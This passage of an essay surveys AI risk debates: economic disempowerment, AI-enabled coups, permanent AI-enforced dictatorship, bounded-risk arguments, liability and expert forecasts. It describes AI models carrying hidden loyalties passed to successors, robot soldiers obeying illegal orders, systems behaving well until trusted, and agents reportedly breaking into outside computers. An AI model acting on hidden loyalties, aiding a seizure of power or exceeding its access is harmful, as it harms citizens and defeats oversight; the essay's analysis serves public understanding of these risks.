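| Share of revenue that comes from wages | 69% | 14% |
| Revenue lost if a tenth of workers leave | $26 billion (10%) | $6 billion (1.4%) |

The last row assumes that before the change, machines stand idle without workers, so total output falls by a tenth. It also assumes that after the change, the machines keep running without workers.

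The government now has 62% more money and could make everyone better off, but it has less reason to. Suppose cutting schools and hospitals would save it $50 billion a year but leave a sicker, less skilled workforce that produced a fifth less. Before the change, the government would lose $52 billion in tax by making the cut, so even a selfish government would keep the spending. After the change, it would lose only $12 billion in tax and come out $38 billion ahead.

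Citizens keep some leverage. They can vote, and in an honest election a party that promised to spend the $420 billion on them should do well. They can also go to court. Those who own shares have an income that doesn't depend on a job. Riots remain a threat as long as the police are human and might sympathise. But citizens have lost most of their ability to hurt the government by refusing to work, which can still help them when a government ignores votes and courts.

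*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this future to rentier states such as Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela, which earn much of their income from oil. It argues that governments should pass taxes on AI now, while they still have a reason to look after their citizens.

Oil states fit the argument only partly. Several Gulf monarchies spend generously on their citizens while giving them little political power, so a state that doesn't need people's taxes may still provide for them. Norway has remained a democracy despite its great oil wealth. It had strong institutions before it found oil, which supports the advice to act early, but most Norwegian adults also still work and pay tax. There is no example yet of what happens when a government needs neither its citizens' money nor their labour.

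### Coups that need few people

In the invented country, power might still be spread among thousands of owners and officials. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how AI could put power in the hands of a few people or just one. AI systems that replaced soldiers and civil servants could be loyal to a single person.

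AI systems might be openly loyal to a leader. In one of Forethought's examples, an army under pressure from a rival power rushes to buy robot soldiers, and their developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. Some of the robots would then carry out illegal orders. The loyalty might also be secret. The head of an AI company could tell its AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty into the next model, which would build it into its successor, and so on until a model with that loyalty was running military equipment. Or a small group might keep the best AI for itself and use it to design weapons or hack the army's machines. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

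All this requires AI much more capable than any available when the report came out in April 2025, and the schemes that depend on loyalty also require institutions to have put AI in important positions. But solving misalignment would not remove the danger, because a plotter needs AI that reliably does what he wants.

Forethought believes countermeasures could make the risk very low if work on them begins now. Developers could train models to refuse to help with coups and have outsiders check them for hidden loyalties. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no one person directs enough of it to seize power. Forethought admits that a determined leader might dismantle many of these safeguards before trying to seize power. But that would take time, and people might notice while they could still object.

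### When a dictatorship would be permanent

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that advanced AI could remove the usual causes of a dictatorship's fall, including rebellion, invasion and the ruler's death. A regime with no serious rival could write its rules into a constitution, train an AI system to enforce them and put that system in charge of the police and army. It could store copies of the system in several places so that no accident destroyed them all, and reload the original from time to time to check that later versions still had the same aims.

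MacAskill adds that rulers might live indefinitely and might be able to design their subjects. He expects most new beings to be AI systems whose preferences somebody has chosen. A dictator who could choose the whole population's preferences would not need to spy on it. Foreign intervention would be impossible if the regime ruled the whole world, and unlikely if technology made every country's defences too strong to break.

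The regime would not need all this at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can hold power for ten years and uses that time to secure the next 20 years, then uses those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A regime with a 90% chance of surviving each decade has about a 35% chance of lasting a century. If the first period is ten years and each later period is twice as long as the last, a regime with a 90% chance of surviving each period has the same 35% chance of surviving ten of them, but they add up to more than 10,000 years.

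A dictatorship is permanent in practice when no successor, subject, rival or mistake is likely to end it. No technology available today can ensure this, and doing so with AI would depend on solving alignment much better than anyone has. A ruler who trained his AI enforcers badly might lose power to them, which would be the kind of takeover that Carlsmith describes. Holden Karnofsky, who argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, listed lock-in among the weakest points of his case in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill also accepts that a dictator might later choose to give up power. The argument that AI could help someone seize a country is therefore better supported than the argument that they could keep it for ever.

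### Would people still be in charge?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that citizens could lose influence once nobody needs their work, but asks why the leaders of states and AI companies would lose theirs. If AI does what they want, they should be able to change course if they dislike the results. On this view, gradual change might concentrate power among a small number of people, but it wouldn't disempower humanity as a whole unless AI was also misaligned.

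Whether a few people or AI systems hold power might make little difference to the excluded majority, but it matters for recovery, because human rulers quarrel, change their minds and may care what happens to their fellow citizens. The main reply is that competition could keep these rulers from changing course. A chief executive may be able to shut off her AI system, but if she overrules it to save jobs, she may lose the company to a rival who doesn't. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* argues that humanity could lose power permanently even if developers knew how to keep AI from resisting shutdown and AI broadly followed the wishes of the people it worked for.

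This reply seems right about individual firms but weaker for governments, because a large state can impose the same rule on every firm within its borders, and two large states can sign a treaty. Leaders with honest AI advisers might get an earlier and clearer warning about this kind of change than any previous government has had. But they would still have to act on it, and the people best placed to act might be the ones gaining most from the change.

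Ordinary people might also keep control as owners and voters. If households or public funds held a large share of AI capital, wages could fall without leaving people poor or powerless. This depends on who owns the shares to begin with, whether people can buy into the fastest-growing firms, and whether courts keep protecting small owners. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. People in democracies have those rights today, but the rights may no longer work once the government can do without the people who hold them. In the invented country, honest elections decide how $420 billion a year is spent, which gives a small group with loyal AI soldiers a strong motive to end those elections.

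In *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, says that gradual accounts of AI risk leave out most of how people would respond. Jedlička thinks Kasirzadeh and Kulveit include the feedback that makes matters worse but ignore the feedback that would slow the process. People who believe a technology threatens them organise, whether or not they are right. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters bargained and went on strike for rules on AI in 2023. Many of those whose jobs AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were.

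Jedlička also doubts that the whole world would change in the same way. The European Union regulates markets and protects workers much more than the United States does, and the Chinese government controls both AI and public debate more tightly. He thinks people whose living depends on AI could come into open conflict with those who have lost out because of it, and that this conflict could stop, reverse or suddenly redirect the change.

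History gives Jedlička some support. The Industrial Revolution brought decades of harsh work and crowded slums, and workers later won votes, unions and shorter hours. But factories stopped when their workers went on strike, and Hollywood studios needed scripts when writers went on strike in 2023. The weavers had much less bargaining power because looms were replacing them, and they lost. The encouraging precedents mostly come from times when someone needed the protesters' work, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that need. According to Jedlička, they assume that an AI-enhanced security apparatus would keep any revolution in check. Resistance therefore seems likely to succeed if it comes early and much less likely if it comes late, but nobody knows how long people will have to act.

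Differences between countries may be a stronger protection. If one country let its citizens lose all influence, people elsewhere could learn from it, take in those who left and put pressure on its government. This protection would fail if one country's lead in AI let it dominate the rest, which Forethought thinks is possible if AI speeds up its own development.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor take many of the same harms seriously, including mass surveillance, inequality, concentrated power and the decline of the free press. They think these harms matter more than catastrophic misalignment if AI is a normal technology. They say their concern is close to Kasirzadeh's, except that her scenario relies heavily on attackers and theirs requires only "the current path of capitalism". They consider these risks extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

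That judgement fits their forecast of slow change. If the forecast is right, societies will have time to correct course while employers and governments still need workers. If AI replaces most human work within a decade or two, the judgement loses much of its support. Their remedy is useful either way. They want governments to prevent power from becoming concentrated, often by making capable AI more widely available. Forethought likewise wants several independent groups to have access to the most capable systems. However, wider access can also put dangerous abilities in the hands of terrorists or make a misaligned system harder to contain.

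### Recognising the point of no return

Sienicki and Sienicki consider disempowerment permanent only when people have no realistic way to regain their influence. Citizens may have almost no say under a military government that still depends on human soldiers and taxpayers, but they have a realistic way to regain it.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as the share of the economy that depends on AI and the share that still goes to human workers. These would give useful warning, but they measure how much a society depends on AI, not whether it can still reverse course. Voters could regularly replace the government and rewrite the rules in a country where AI produced 90% of output. Reversing course could be harder in a country where AI produced only 40%, if all of that were in the police and the army.

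We would learn more from a failed attempt at reversal. Suppose a newly elected parliament orders a ministry to take pension decisions back from AI. The ministry says it no longer has trained staff, spends two years hiring them, and then complies. That is expensive but bounded. The harm would no longer be bounded if a government with a clear majority and full legal authority repeatedly failed to reverse such a change because the systems and their owners carried on without its cooperation, and if no strike, court, mutiny or foreign power could make the next attempt succeed.

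Confirmation that a change had become irreversible would come too late to act on, and MacAskill warns that the real point of no return could come well before the tools for permanent control exist. The more useful signs come earlier: elections stop changing AI policy, each reversal is harder than the last, and armed forces could operate without anyone able to refuse an order. Governments can also test for the problem by handing an important AI-run service back to people for a month and seeing whether they can still run it.

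## The case for treating AI risks as serious but bounded

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will end humanity's future. In the second half of their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI brings familiar kinds of danger, which societies can limit with methods that already work for aircraft, food and computer networks. They consider accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, but expect systemic harms, such as inequality and mass surveillance, to matter most.

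### Accidents and races between companies

Accidents are the easiest case for this view. A company whose AI agent loses orders or crashes trucks usually pays for the damage, so it has a reason to borrow safeguards from other kinds of engineering. It can give the agent access only to what the task requires, make its actions reversible, and stop it automatically when it crosses a set limit. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation where this motive is too weak. They also acknowledge an exception in which one company's agent controls almost every consumer device. A single error could then destroy data everywhere, and the company's later bankruptcy would not undo the harm.

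In an arms race, companies neglect safety because a careful firm would lose business to a reckless one. This happened in American garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation, where workers and customers bore the cost of accidents until regulation made the companies bear it. Narayanan and Kapoor's modern example is self-driving cars, where the less careful companies lost out instead. Waymo was cautious and has the best safety record. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture.

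A few car companies are a small sample, and the example depends on conditions that AI laboratories don't share. When a driverless car hits someone, the company responsible is easy to identify, and a regulator can take the car off the road. In the United States, developers of general-purpose models don't need a licence that a regulator could revoke. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media went worse than cars, partly because researchers still can't agree on how much harm recommendation algorithms do. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

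They are less worried about races between countries. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because an accident at a power station mostly hurts the country that built it. The power station comparison suits a badly run hospital system, but not an agent that breaks into another country's computers, as OpenAI's did in Australia.

### Misuse and misalignment

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this can never be the main defence against misuse, because a model often can't tell what a request is for. A persuasive email might be an advertisement or part of a fraud. A criminal can ask for the email in one conversation and for a list of a firm's employees in another, and neither request looks suspicious. The better defences act after the model has responded: filters that catch the email, browsers that block the fake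 website, and staff who know what to look for. These defences improved over decades of attacks by humans, and defenders can use AI too. Google, for example, has added language models to the tools it uses to find flaws in open-source software.

The same defences would help against a misaligned system, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative danger on their list. They call a risk speculative when its true level may be zero and research might show this. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. The risk of nuclear war is different, because no amount of observation today would settle whether a war will happen.

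A speculative risk in this sense isn't necessarily small. Astronomers kept watching the asteroid YR4 because its 2% chance of impact could have risen to 100%. They could do so safely, but some of the evidence about very capable AI will be available only after somebody has built it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue more directly that organisations would weed out systems that take orders too literally, because they give a system more responsibility only after it has done well with less. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. This is a good reason to expect few disasters from overly literal systems. The argument is weaker against a system that behaves well until people trust it, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as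 an engineering problem that AI will also help to detect. It also doesn't cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which had not earned anyone's trust because they were still in testing.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Governments could respond to these dangers by limiting who has the most capable AI, for example by requiring licences, restricting chip exports, or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation and mostly oppose it. Knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become harsher every year. Nonproliferation would also leave everyone dependent on a few approved models, where one flaw could affect every product built on them.

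They prefer resilience, a society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. Some of their recommendations would help whatever AI turns out to be like, including early warning systems, whistleblower protection, a healthy free press and more technical expertise in government. One exception is their support for open releases of capable models, which they accept could make a superintelligence harder to control.

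Kapoor and Narayanan argue in a May 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restricting access provides at most a short delay. They would use that time to help schools, hospitals and power grid operators find weaknesses in their systems, and to screen orders for synthetic biology materials more carefully. They add that the slow economic change they forecast would not protect against misuse, because attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI.

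They admit that governments have done little to build resilience. A president can restrict a few companies with one order, whereas resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and the US federal government is not known for doing any of these well. This is awkward for the bounded view, because if harm stays limited only when defences are good, a forecast of limited harm is partly a forecast that governments will build those defences.

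### When there is no second attempt

Resilience requires people to survive the shock with enough power to respond. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) objects, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that people would probably get only one chance against a superintelligence. For example, a hospital with good backups can recover from a cyberattack, but not while the attacker still controls the hospital.

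One reply is that people would have many chances to intervene before then. They could decline to build a superintelligence, refuse it access to weapons, keep human workers in the industries it depends on, or turn it off. Swoboda and colleagues think the early opportunities are real but doubt any that come after a superintelligence exists. Their doubt seems right if a superintelligence appears suddenly. If AI improves slowly, though, people would get practice with many systems that were dangerous but beatable.

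Narayanan seems to accept this limit to the argument. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the normal technology framework is correct unless some discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement. The case for bounded harm therefore depends on fairly continuous progress, so it can't be evidence that progress will be continuous.

The condition matters most for open models. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to promote openness cautiously and to be ready to change course if AI develops differently. But nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. A government can change its policy on the next release, which may be enough if danger grows gradually, but not if the previous release was the dangerous one. The two sides largely agree on most of the other measures.

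### What has happened to wages and jobs

If AI's harms are bounded, many of them should appear in ordinary statistics, where people can see them and react. One such statistic is workers' share of national income. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits came to 49.6% of US gross domestic income (the total people and firms earn from producing the country's output), while corporate profits took a record share. In an economy of a little over $30 trillion, each percentage point is worth about $300 billion a year.

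AI is a poor explanation for most of the decline in labour's share of income. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, charts a different measure, covering businesses outside farming. On that measure, labour's share fell 12.5 percentage points, from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026. It has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so at least nine of those points had probably been lost by 2010, more than a decade before ChatGPT. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the fall to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

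Economists disagree about why American workers' share of economic output has fallen. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) lists weaker bargaining power, automation in general, and changes in how businesses record their income. According to Roytburg's *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026), the economist Gregory Daco says that the recent gains in productivity also predate AI. AI may still have contributed to the latest drop, to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*), but the national figures can't separate its effect from those of other causes.

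Employment shows even less. In their May essay, Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the journalist Derek Thompson that unemployment below 5%, average economic growth, and rising employment and pay in some jobs that had looked vulnerable are what one would expect from a normal technology. They had already noted substantial losses in a few occupations, such as copywriting and translation. A translator who loses her living is seriously harmed, but a government can retrain or compensate her and tax the firms that gained. Figures from an economy with nearly full employment can't show whether it would still choose to do so after AI had replaced most workers.

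### Fraud, discrimination and false information

Fraud is easier to count than most harms, though the figures rarely show AI's part in it. In April 2025 the FBI put reported losses from internet crime in 2024 at $16.6 billion. That total includes many conventional scams and leaves out losses that victims never reported. Individual cases show what AI adds. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which the other people, including a senior executive, were fakes. Banks and companies can respond by confirming large payments another way, which takes time and money but no new technology.

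Discrimination by software can affect far more people than one prejudiced manager could. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed an age discrimination claim against Workday, which sells hiring software, to proceed on behalf of applicants across the country. Workday, which denies discriminating, had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period concerned. That figure does not show how many rejections were unfair, but even a small bias in such a widely used product deserves attention. If the software had wrongly rejected one application in a thousand, that would have been 1.1 million rejections.

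False information can do damage far out of proportion to the error. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) retells a CNN report about a US military analyst who used a chatbot to write about the cargo of a Chinese ship. The chatbot's output falsely listed parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to board the ship, and planes were in the air when officials found the mistake and called off the operation. The article also links a strike that killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls to officers who used the AI tool Maven to choose targets in minutes and assumed it would catch errors in their intelligence.

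None of these systems wanted anything, and none was close to superintelligent. Jacobin concludes that the debate about extinction is largely beside the point. The ship case supports the slightly different conclusion that an ordinary error by a mediocre chatbot can start a disaster whose size depends on weapons and governments. The harm in that case stayed small because someone checked in time, but a war between two nuclear powers might not have stayed small.

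### What liability and insurance can handle

Courts and insurers turn many harms into costs that a company can plan for. If a firm's AI system injures a customer, the customer can sue, and the prospect of paying damages gives the firm a reason to prevent the injury. Insurance spreads the cost and can also encourage caution, because an insurer may charge more to a firm that gives its AI agents unlimited access to its accounts.

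Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of a $10 million loss caused by AI. An insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, totaling $1 billion. If it charges each firm $120,000, it collects $1.2 billion, and claims will exceed that in only about one year in fifty as long as the losses are independent. Now suppose all the firms use the same model, and the 1% is the chance that a shared flaw hits every one of them at once. The expected loss is still $1 billion a year, but the insurer owes nothing in most years and $100 billion in a year when the flaw hits, more than 80 times that year's premiums. In late 2025, some US insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies.

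Liability also weakens when the possible damage is greater than a company's wealth. Imagine a developer worth $50 billion whose new model has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. Society's expected loss is $10 billion, but the developer can't pay more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. Its shareholders would see a $2 billion safeguard as a waste of money, even if it removed the whole danger. Compulsory insurance would help up to the limit of the policy. American nuclear power works roughly like this. Operators share a pool of about $16 billion for a major accident, and Congress decides what to do about anything above that.

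Some harms never reach a court. A worker whose wages stagnate because of AI usually has no grounds to sue, since replacing workers with machines is legal. Someone who comes to believe a falsehood may not know which system produced it, and Narayanan and Kapoor name uncertainty about causes as one of the main limits of liability. After an extinction, no one would be left to sue, and an AI system that had taken control would have little reason to obey a judgment. For those outcomes, legal pressure has to come beforehand, through rules that apply whether or not anyone has suffered a loss.

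### What 272 experts expect by 2030

The most detailed recent estimates of harm come from Saeri and colleagues, who used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons, over the five years to 2030. Experts rated only the risks within their expertise, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people. To rate a risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

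The catastrophic level included more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, as well as civilization-scale damage to things like democracy and privacy. Experts gave one set of answers assuming no additional measures against AI risks ("business as usual") and another assuming sensible, cost-effective efforts by governments and organisations ("pragmatic mitigations"). The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for eight of the risks.

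| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or hacking | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |
| Environmental harm | above 10% | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | above 10% | 11% |

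Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had a probability above 10%. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%. The experts thought that users and the public were most exposed to the risks, and that governments and developers of general-purpose AI were most responsible for reducing them. Saeri and colleagues see a moral hazard in this, because the companies best able to prevent harm would not suffer most of it.

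The survey paper also gives good reasons for caution about its numbers. The participants specialise in AI risk and have no record of accurate forecasting, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. About 79% of them came from Europe or North America. The averages are uncertain even as a summary of opinion, with a 95% confidence interval of 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks. The survey did not define "pragmatic mitigations" precisely, so two experts may have imagined quite different policies, and it did not ask which measures would work. A small change in the definition of catastrophe could also move some risks above or below the 10% threshold.

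Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 risks. The risks overlap, so a single cyberattack could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but if the same few events accounted for all the risks, it could be little more than the 21.5% for the largest.

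None of these figures is a probability of extinction. An expert who expected AI to cost workers $100 billion, about a third of 1% of annual US output, could rate inequality as catastrophic without expecting anyone to die. The experts also did not have to say whether people could recover. Saeri and colleagues contrast their results with those of forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at about 800 million deaths, where estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The highest of those estimates is about a sixtieth of the panel's figure for dangerous capabilities.

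The survey doesn't show that the harms are bounded either. Its top level of harm has no upper limit, so it groups a $101 billion fraud with the death of everyone. The survey can fairly be cited as evidence that the harms are serious, but the claim that they are limited needs other evidence.

### Do warnings of extinction serve AI companies?

Some critics think the talk of extinction is partly a sales technique. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that AI companies are spending so much that they need investors to believe they are selling the most powerful technology in history, and that saying a product could wipe out civilization makes it seem capable of ordinary tasks such as answering emails. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology leaders of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves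 as the only people who can make it safe. A company might also benefit from strict licensing that it could afford and its smaller rivals could not.

Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence of such effects and found little. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the dangers of their products, so a company that exaggerated the dangers of its own would be doing something unusual and risky. In 2024, whistleblowers complained that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep staff from reporting safety risks to regulators, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to advertise the danger.

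Companies can also have an interest in playing down existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues quote Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, who wanted people to focus on current problems and was sceptical of speculative predictions. Anyone who discounts warnings because they serve a company's commercial interest should discount reassurances for the same reason.

Serazio himself says that the risks can be real even if the warnings are good for business. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, also suspect self-interest behind executives' calls to slow down, but think dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Self-interest is a reason to give a chief executive's word less weight, but it has no bearing on an argument that anyone can check. Many of the people who make the existential argument don't work for AI companies, and Bostrom published his version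 in 2002, before companies had today's AI products to sell.

### Do they distract from present harm?

Critics also complain that people who worry about extinction neglect the harm AI is already doing. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today. After the Hugging Face intrusion and Coxon's resignation, Sinha (2026) complained in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" the public and political debate.

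*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments on how such narratives affect individuals, with 10,800 participants in all. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various risks.

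The doomsday headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, false information and job losses, which participants rated as more likely than existential ones whatever they had read. One result from the second experiment suggested distraction, as people who had read the doomsday headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, they rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance.

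This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry and that concern about extinction uses it up. It is much weaker evidence about institutions. Reading five headlines is very different from working for years under a minister who focuses on extinction, and a regulator's staff and budget are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

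The evidence on institutions is thinner, but it doesn't suggest that they have stopped paying attention to present harms. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) reports that news coverage of AI risk concentrates more on tangible harms to society than academic research does. Swoboda and colleagues still accept that some trade-offs between addressing present harms and preventing catastrophe are likely, since measures such as cleaning biased training data may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. Measuring these trade-offs would require comparing how agencies and research funders divided their money and staff before and after extinction became a popular subject.

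## Estimates of the probability and their reliability

Estimates of P(doom), the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, span almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, while Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks, thinks it is effectively zero. Carlsmith reached his 5% estimate by multiplying the probabilities he gave to six premises. Most surveys instead ask for a single probability of the whole outcome, and the answers depend heavily on who responds and how the question is worded.

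### What AI researchers said in 2023

A widely quoted estimate of 5% comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In the autumn of 2023 it invited about 20,000 researchers who had published in any of six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. Each participant received one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (Grace, Stewart et al., *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

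| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very large probabilities. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers to the first version ran from 0% to 70%. The 5% median comes from a deeply divided group, so it is misleading to present it as a consensus among AI researchers.

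The researchers also changed their minds about speed much more than about risk. In 2022 they gave even odds that by 2060 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, they moved that date to 2047, but their median answer to the first extinction question was still 5%. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* lists those results as still to come. The 2023 answers predate all the incidents with AI agents in 2026.

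### Tournaments and expert panels

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. According to the institute's summary, written with Hadshar, the experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was 1% (*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*), so their median for AI was more than a third of that.

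The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked about an AI-caused catastrophe on the same scale, one that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Forecasters also gave estimates assuming each of two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The experts' medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which also gives the median forecast of four leading AI models.

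| Forecasters and assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, no assumption | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' 5% for 2100 is less than half the 12% from the tournament. This is poor evidence that experts have become less worried, because the two groups had different members. The gap between the scenarios is more informative because the same people gave estimates for both. They thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe about five times as likely by 2050 or 2100, and about twelve times as likely by 2030. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that the risk rises because fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective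 laws before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

None of these figures is a probability of existential catastrophe. They include disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, and people could recover from most of those, so the figures are too high as estimates of existential risk. They also leave out a permanent takeover that kills few people, and including it would raise the estimates.

The panel considered bounded harm far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The experts' median is about 30 times their median for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Much of the difference comes from the lower threshold for harm. The same is true of the high figures from Saeri and colleagues, whose top level of harm could also be a financial loss.

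### What Anthropic's staff said in September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of work on pretraining, the stage in which models learn from vast quantities of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two Anthropic employees then publicly supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger did so in the post in which he personally estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, and that more senior employees are more concerned.

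Hubinger also called the risk from current models "low", according to The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026). This is compatible with his estimate for the next decade, which also covers systems that nobody has built yet. He added that Anthropic was not clearly on track to have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Someone who doubts that superintelligence will arrive within ten years could share his view of alignment and still give a much lower estimate.

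Nolan notes that Hubinger's estimate is close to the 10% that researchers had given when AI Impacts asked about losing control of AI. But the two estimates are for very different risks. The researchers were considering all future time and could count permanent disempowerment, while Hubinger meant the death of everyone within ten years. If the risk continued at 10% per decade, the cumulative risk would exceed 50% by 2100. The danger might instead be concentrated in the years when superintelligence first appears, but Hubinger's answer to the researchers' question would presumably be well above 10%.

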